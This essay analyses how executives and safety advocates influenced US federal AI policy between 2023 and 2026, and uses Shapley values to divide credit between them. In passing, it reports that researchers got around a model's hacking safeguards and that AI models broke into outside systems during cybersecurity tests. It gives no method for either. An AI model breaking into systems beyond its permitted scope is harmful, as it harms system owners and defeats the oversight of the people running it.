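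The federal action of 2023 faded when Altman withdrew his support, as it should have if it had depended on company support. But his testimony can't have caused the reversal, because Trump had revoked Biden's order more than three months earlier, and the Republican platform had promised to do so in July 2024. The political change may instead have influenced Altman. Mowshowitz's main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. If a new president changed both the policy and Altman's message, the two would have changed together even if Altman had no effect on policy.

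The companies were also divided. In 2025, the White House supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and, after it failed in Congress, endorsed a major AI bill in California. Sacks, the president's adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering," according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). He treated its support for some rules as a reason to distrust it, so a company's support may help only with officials who are already inclined to act.

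### How Mythos alarmed the administration

In April 2026 the same administration began to change its approach. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that it said could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of companies so they could fix their software first.

On 7 April the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's new AI, Mythos. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. Weeks later he called cyberattacks "our biggest risk" and said they had been for years, according to Fortune (2026). JPMorgan, Microsoft and Amazon were among the first companies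 with access to Mythos, so their executives could learn about the danger from their own staff.

Vance took longer to react publicly but moved further from his earlier position. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reported that a White House briefing helped alarm him. He then held a call with Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of Google and Microsoft, and warned them that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants.

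Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei on 17 April 2026. At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) attributes Wiles's interest to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector. Anthropic had very little goodwill to draw on, so charm probably doesn't explain the meeting, though it might explain some of the attention Altman got in 2023.

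Company executives still played a part in Mythos's influence on Washington. Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with officials before releasing it, and the decision to withhold it was itself a warning. A similar warning had not been enough in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse and Washington did not respond in a comparable way. Officials probably paid attention to Mythos because they did not have to take Anthropic's word for the danger. The model had found real flaws that other companies could check, and within weeks OpenAI had a model that was nearly as capable, according to both its own tests and those of Britain's AI Security Institute.

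### The June order

By early May the White House was preparing an executive order on testing new AI models. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* reported that Anthropic had been asking for more government evaluation of AI systems, while OpenAI's latest policy paper had focused on tax reform and a four-day week. Both companies supported the draft order, which would let developers volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. People at the leading companies told Axios they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

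Trump was to sign the order on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to object. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, feared that voluntary tests would turn into licensing in practice.

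The advocates had little success that week. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had just signed a letter asking Trump to require tests and government approval for powerful models, but he then balked even at voluntary tests. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted." If Trump saw it that way too, its association with people who feared catastrophe hurt its chances. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored government testing before release.

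On 2 June, Trump signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for officials to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models are covered. The order also includes a statement that it does not authorize compulsory licensing, but the draft Trump refused to sign contained the same sentence. If nothing else caused the change, the callers appear to have won a 12-day delay and a much shorter testing period.

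They did not stop the order, probably because officials inside the government also wanted it. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had privately complained about slow progress even before the cancellation.

### One phone call from Amazon

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration imposed something close to one. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, and Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they urged him to tell Bessent. The next day, 12 June, the Commerce Department required government approval before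 any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it took both models offline for almost three weeks.

Jassy was credible because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the restrictions. But his call may have affected when officials imposed the controls more than whether they did. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and officials already distrusted Anthropic for giving Mythos to more organizations than they had approved. Jassy had also told Bessent that every frontier company's models worried him, but officials applied the controls to only one company.

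No company had asked for these controls, and Anthropic fought them, so they are the clearest evidence that the government could restrict frontier AI without the affected company's support.

### The September accord

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* compared the rival plans for Washington that company leaders were by then publishing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that companies would fund and the government would oversee. Amodei wanted compulsory safety tests. Zuckerberg thought spreading powerful AI widely was the better protection.

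More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies also signed a petition asking for international tools to slow AI development if it began to escape human control. They were neither executives nor outside advocates, and Altman said OpenAI's researchers had helped shape the text. Altman mainly used his own White House meetings to discuss what OpenAI's next models would be able to do, so officials were again learning about new capabilities from the company that was about to sell them.

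On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors, oversight by independent board members, and work to stop their systems from hacking others. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord was voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says Trump "extracted" it from the companies, but other reporting suggests that Meta offered it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he pitched it at the dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

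Zuckerberg had lobbied against voluntary government testing in May, so he probably had not come to support regulation by September. An accord that let companies choose their own auditors would have suited him better than a law. Amodei called the accord only "a start," while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility."

The break-ins help explain why Trump wanted an agreement, but they had been public for two months. Zuckerberg's proposal, and perhaps the midterm elections five weeks later, better explain the timing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cited a September poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.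 Trump therefore had reason to respond to voters' concern about AI, but to do so gently because of his alliance with the industry.

### The four periods side by side

In the table, a "capability shock" is a sudden demonstration that AI can do something most officials had not expected. The table leaves out 2024, when the White House was mostly carrying out the order Biden had signed in October 2023.

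| Period | Did advocates press? | Did frontier company leaders ask for rules? | Was there a capability shock? | President | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2022 | Yes | Occasionally | No, or none that reached the general public | Obama, Trump, Biden | Research plans, voluntary guidance, limits on chip sales to China |
| 2023 | Yes | Yes, Altman above all | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Biden | Voluntary commitments, then an order with a reporting duty |
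| 2025 | Yes | Divided; Altman opposed approval before release | DeepSeek's model from China | Trump | Revoked Biden's order and promoted growth |
| 2026 | Yes | Divided; Anthropic and OpenAI backed voluntary tests | Mythos, then AI agents that broke into outside systems | Trump | Voluntary testing, export controls on Anthropic, a voluntary accord |

Advocates pressed in every period, including those when the government did little about frontier AI, so their pressure was not enough to produce action. But the table can't show whether it was necessary, because it includes no period when company executives asked for rules and advocates did not press. In 2023 and 2026, the advocates may have contributed something that officials would otherwise have lacked.

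Comparing 2025 with 2026 is most useful because Trump was president in both years. A change of president can explain why policy turned toward growth in 2025, but not why officials started restricting and testing models 15 months later. Mythos is the obvious explanation, since several of the officials involved cited it and they began to act within days. Sacks had left his post shortly before, which might have made action easier, but he still had enough influence to stop a signing ceremony with a phone call. Voters had also become more hostile to AI and its data centers, but their hostility had been building for months and better explains the accord than the emergency meetings in April.

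But a capability shock does not always lead to regulation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors and politicians, and speakers at the May hearing mostly cited it as a reason to move faster. Mythos, by contrast, was an American model that threatened American banks. The officials' response seems to have depended as much on what they feared as on how surprised they were.

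Four periods are too few to show which causes mattered. If each of the four suspected causes (advocates, company requests, a shock and a sympathetic president) is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations. The four periods cover at most four of them, and none of the eight without advocates. It can also be unclear whether a cause was present. A researcher who counted Anthropic's views in 2025 as company support would draw a different lesson from that year than one who counted only Altman's.

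The later years also can't serve as a clean test of what caused the events of 2023, because some of what happened in them was a reaction to those events. Trump's first act on AI in 2025 was to undo what Biden had done in 2023, and Sacks opposed the voluntary tests of 2026 because he thought they would lead to the licensing that Altman had once suggested.

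## Whether the two effects can be separated

Between 2015 and 2026, executives never asked for rules while advocates stayed silent, so nobody can observe what the executives would have achieved alone in 2023. Hypothetical numbers can still illustrate what separating the two groups' effects would mean, and why people who agree on every fact might divide the credit differently.

### Dividing a shared result

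Suppose the chance of major federal action on frontier AI by the end of 2023 was 0.4 if neither group pressed for it, because ChatGPT and the government's own plans would have had some effect anyway. Suppose also that the chance was 0.6 if only the executives pressed for it, 0.5 if only the advocates did, and 0.8 if both did. These figures are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

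Together, the executives and the advocates raised the chance of federal action from 0.4 to 0.8. Without the executives, the chance would have been 0.5, so their counterfactual effect was 0.3. Without the advocates, it would have been 0.6, so their effect was 0.2. The two effects add up to 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 increase the groups produced together.

The extra 0.1 comes from double counting. On their own, the executives add 0.2 and the advocates add 0.1. A further 0.1 appears only when both groups press, perhaps because a senator finds a warning more convincing when both groups give it. That 0.1 disappears if either group is removed, so each group's counterfactual effect includes all of it.

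The Shapley value is a way of dividing the credit so that the shares add up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, as Hart notes in *Shapley Value* (2008). Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines players joining a coalition one at a time in random order. A player's value is the average amount that the coalition gains when that player joins:

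*φ*(*i*) = average of [*v*(*P* and *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *P* is the set of players who arrived before player *i*, *v* is what a set of players can achieve, and the average covers every possible order. In the example, *v* is the chance of federal action.

Two groups can arrive in only two orders. If the executives arrive first, they add 0.2 and the advocates then add 0.2. If the advocates arrive first, they add 0.1 and the executives then add 0.3. The executives' average is 0.25 and the advocates' is 0.15, which add up to 0.4. This splits the shared 0.1 equally between the groups. The orders are used only for the calculation, so the result doesn't depend on Altman having reached Congress two months before the pause letter.

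Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a few simple conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that interchangeable players get the same share. But the shares depend on who counts as a player. Suppose the calculation includes ChatGPT as a third player, and that without it the chance of action would have been zero whatever the two groups did. ChatGPT's share of the total of 0.8 is then 0.58, the executives' is 0.13 and the advocates' is 0.08. Removing the executives would still lower the chance of action by 0.3, and removing the advocates would lower it by 0.2, as before. Their Shapley values fall only because the average now includes orders in which they are added before ChatGPT and make no difference.

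*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which the Indian government vaccinates children and a charity sends parents reminders. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one player, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Giving "the advocates" a share of the credit for federal action in 2023 likewise requires deciding whether the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are one player or two.

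### Each enough alone, or both needed

The first example is a mild case, in which each group helps alone and helps a little more when the other also acts. The extremes are overdetermination, in which either group alone would have been enough to raise the chance to 0.8, and joint necessity, in which neither group achieves anything without the other. The numbers in the table are again invented.

| | First example | Overdetermination | Joint necessity |
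|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with neither group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance with executives alone | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance with advocates alone | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance with both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss from removing executives | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Loss from removing advocates | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Executives' Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advocates' Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

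Courts have long struggled with overdetermination. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two people who carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. A court that asks only whether the house would have survived without a particular fire has to clear both people, which seems absurd to almost everyone.

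Shapley's example of trading gloves illustrates joint necessity. One person has a left glove and another has a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless, so each person's value is 50 cents, although neither could earn anything without the other. If a second person with a left glove joins them, the owner of the right glove gets 67 cents and the other two get 17 cents each. Something similar could have happened in 2023 if officials needed to hear warnings from both inside and outside the industry. If several advocacy groups could have given the outside warning but only Altman could have given the inside one, most of the credit would go to him.

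### What a funder and a historian would want to know

A funder deciding in early 2023 whether to pay for an open letter needs to know what the letter would add to what others would do anyway. If the executives are certain to speak, the letter adds nothing under overdetermination and 0.4 under joint necessity. The Shapley value is 0.2 in both cases, so the funder could not use it to determine whether the letter would make a difference.

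The Shapley value works better than the counterfactual effect for adding up results afterward. In the first example, if an advocacy group and a company's policy team each reported their counterfactual effect to their backers, their claims would total 0.5 for a gain of 0.4. Sempere thinks funders should also use the Shapley value for planning. He imagines twenty people who can each do 10 units of good alone, or can all join a project that does 100 units but needs every one of them. Each person in the project has a counterfactual effect of 100, so they all stay, and the world gets 100 units instead of 200. Each person's Shapley value is only 5, so if they used that measure they would return to their own work. Funders who plan together risk the same mistake if they use the counterfactual effect, but a funder whose choice will not change what others do can safely use it.

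A historian asking whether the October executive order would have existed without the pause letter should measure the counterfactual effect. But if Washington would have acted without the executives, and also without the advocates, the historian should not conclude that neither group mattered. Ferey and Dehez argue that a person can contribute to a harm without having been necessary for it. Some lawyers therefore ask whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. When two fires burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, each fire passes this test. Each group also passes if either alone would have been enough to bring about federal action.

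That test identifies causes without measuring them. *Responsibility and blame*, a paper on formal models of causation, proposes scoring an act by how many other things would have to change before it became decisive. The score is 1 if nothing else would have to change and 1/2 if one thing would. In a simple yes-or-no version of the table, each group scores 1/2 under overdetermination and 1 under joint necessity, so this measure distinguishes the cases that the Shapley value treats alike. Oddly, though, it gives two people who dump very different amounts of waste the same score of 1/2, even if one of them dumped 900 pounds.

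A historian would learn more from the four chances than from any single measure in the table, since all the measures are calculated from them. The chances are hard to estimate for 2023 because only the case with both groups happened.

### When one group works through the other

All of these calculations treat the executives' decision to ask for rules as independent of the advocates. Suppose instead that the executives have a 0.5 chance of asking for rules if nobody has campaigned about AI's dangers, and a 0.9 chance if advocates have. Using the first example's figures, the chance of federal action is:

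With advocacy: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

Without advocacy: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

The advocates' total effect is therefore 0.27. A researcher who assumed that the executives were speaking would find an effect of only 0.2 and miss the advocates' part in getting them to speak. If advocacy had left the executives' chance of speaking at 0.5, its effect would have been 0.15, so the other 0.12 passes through the executives.

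Executives can also make advocates more influential. If executives' support raises the chance that officials listen to advocates from 0.5 to 0.9, the executives' total effect rises from 0.3 to 0.33. When each group adds to the other's influence, each group's total includes some of the other's work, and adding the totals counts that work twice.

Courts face a similar problem when one person's wrongdoing affects how much damage a later person does. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, recommend a weighted Shapley value, which divides the damage first by causation and then by responsibility. A historian of 2023 would have to choose the weights without the legal standards that help a court set them.

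### What Altman took from the advocates

Altman's writing from 2015 is the best evidence that advocates influenced an executive. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best thing he had seen on the dangers of machines smarter than people. *Machine intelligence, part 2* proposed a new federal agency. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and outsiders would review parts of the code. The people Altman thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei; Holden Karnofsky, who later joined OpenAI's board; and Luke Muehlhauser, whose 2023 list of policy ideas included licensing.

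The new agency and the outside checks both reappeared in Altman's Senate testimony eight years later, which makes the origin of the licensing proposal harder to trace. Muehlhauser published his list before Altman testified, but in 2015 he had read Altman's plan for an agency, which did not then mention licenses. The two men may have borrowed from each other, or from the same books, for years.

Altman had influences besides advocates. VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* noted that his post followed public remarks about AI by Elon Musk and Bill Gates. That June, Altman wrote to Musk about a "regulation letter" and suggested releasing it once the AI laboratory they were planning was under way. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public mostly through Musk's lawsuit. Evidently, Altman was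 willing to ask for rules as the head of an AI laboratory even before OpenAI existed.

The advocates' influence on Altman therefore seems to have come mostly before 2023. If by that January he already had a 0.9 chance of asking for rules, whatever the advocates did next, their total effect during the year would be 0.19 instead of 0.27. A historian could reasonably start in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, or with the pause letter, but starting in 2014 would give the advocates more credit.

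Starting even earlier could attribute more of the effect to the advocates. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many people in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai." The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the remark about OpenAI, and the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the post. Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. Yudkowsky had spent years warning against it, so Altman may have been teasing. But if the remark about OpenAI is even partly true, one of the most alarmed advocates helped bring about the company that released ChatGPT. Some of the 0.4 that the example assigns to neither group would then belong to the advocates, although they did not intend this effect.

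The extinction statement is the clearest case of advocates getting executives to act in 2023. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the Center for AI Safety released the statement after convincing major industry figures to voice their concerns publicly. Some of them may have needed more convincing than Altman, who needed little. Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected a pause, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief science officer then endorsed the statement.

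The center got these signatures with a statement that asked for much less than the pause letter. Altman had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause," and Meyer pointed out that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced but left out the call for a pause. Advocates could work through executives in 2023 if they omitted the demands the companies disliked most.

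### How the executives helped the advocates

The signatures also made the center's warning more newsworthy. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported that Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the statement "without precedent" because technology entrepreneurs were saying that their own work could wipe out humanity. A statement signed only by professors would not have been unusual in that way.

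The organizers seem to have understood this. They titled their announcement on an online forum *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, naming the laboratories first. The Center for AI Safety wrote on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that the text was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. That page listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before the chief executives. It also classed Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as AI scientists and Altman as another notable figure, so the center's list did not separate executives from experts.

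Some people who wanted regulation then used the executives' words to argue for it. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, told Vincent that people in the industry had now stated explicitly that "they want to be regulated." The extinction statement had not mentioned regulation, so Leahy was probably combining it with Altman's testimony. The White House press secretary also treated the extinction statement as the industry's when she attributed it to Musk and chief executives.

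Comparing the two letters can't reliably show how much the executives' signatures mattered. Hardly anyone from the leading companies signed the pause letter, but the two letters also asked for very different things, and much happened in the two months between them, including Altman's testimony. Any difference in how officials received them could therefore have another cause.

### Which outcomes allow separation

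Policy options are the easiest of the four outcomes to trace, because proposals have dates and distinctive wording. Researchers can use these to trace the licensing proposal to people outside the companies in April 2023. They can also trace policy ideas on a large scale. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI, and found that universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length.

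Tracing an idea to a public comment shows that someone offered it to the government, but officials may have ignored the comment. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also repeat a warning from earlier work on regulatory capture that a rule can match what a group wanted even if the group didn't cause it. Tracing can therefore identify who supplied an option more reliably than who got officials to adopt it.

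The two groups' effects on the two White House decisions can be partly separated. The voluntary commitments required companies to sign them, so executives were necessary for that document and advocates were not, though advocates may have made it likelier or stronger. The executive order required only Biden's signature. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in a paper that company staff and outside researchers wrote together, so the match does not show which group influenced the order.

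It is harder to say who influenced which risks officials worried about. Bruce Reed connected some of his fears to one meeting with Tristan Harris's group, so advocates can claim a little credit for those. No official has given a similar account of how loss of human control got into the order. If an official first heard about that danger from Altman, the argument was one that Altman thought Bostrom's book explained best, so the question of which group persuaded the official may have no useful answer. The philosopher Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility cannot always be divided among its members, as *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) notes.

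The two groups' effects on general attention to AI mostly cannot be separated. ChatGPT, Altman's first visits to Congress, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came within four months, and any of them could have convinced a senator that AI was worth a hearing. If ChatGPT was enough by itself, neither group made much difference to whether officials noticed AI, though either could have made them notice sooner. Better records would help only a little. An email showing that a committee was planning its hearing before the pause letter reached the news would rule out the letter as the cause of that hearing, but it would not show whether the cause was Altman's visits or the chatbot he was demonstrating.
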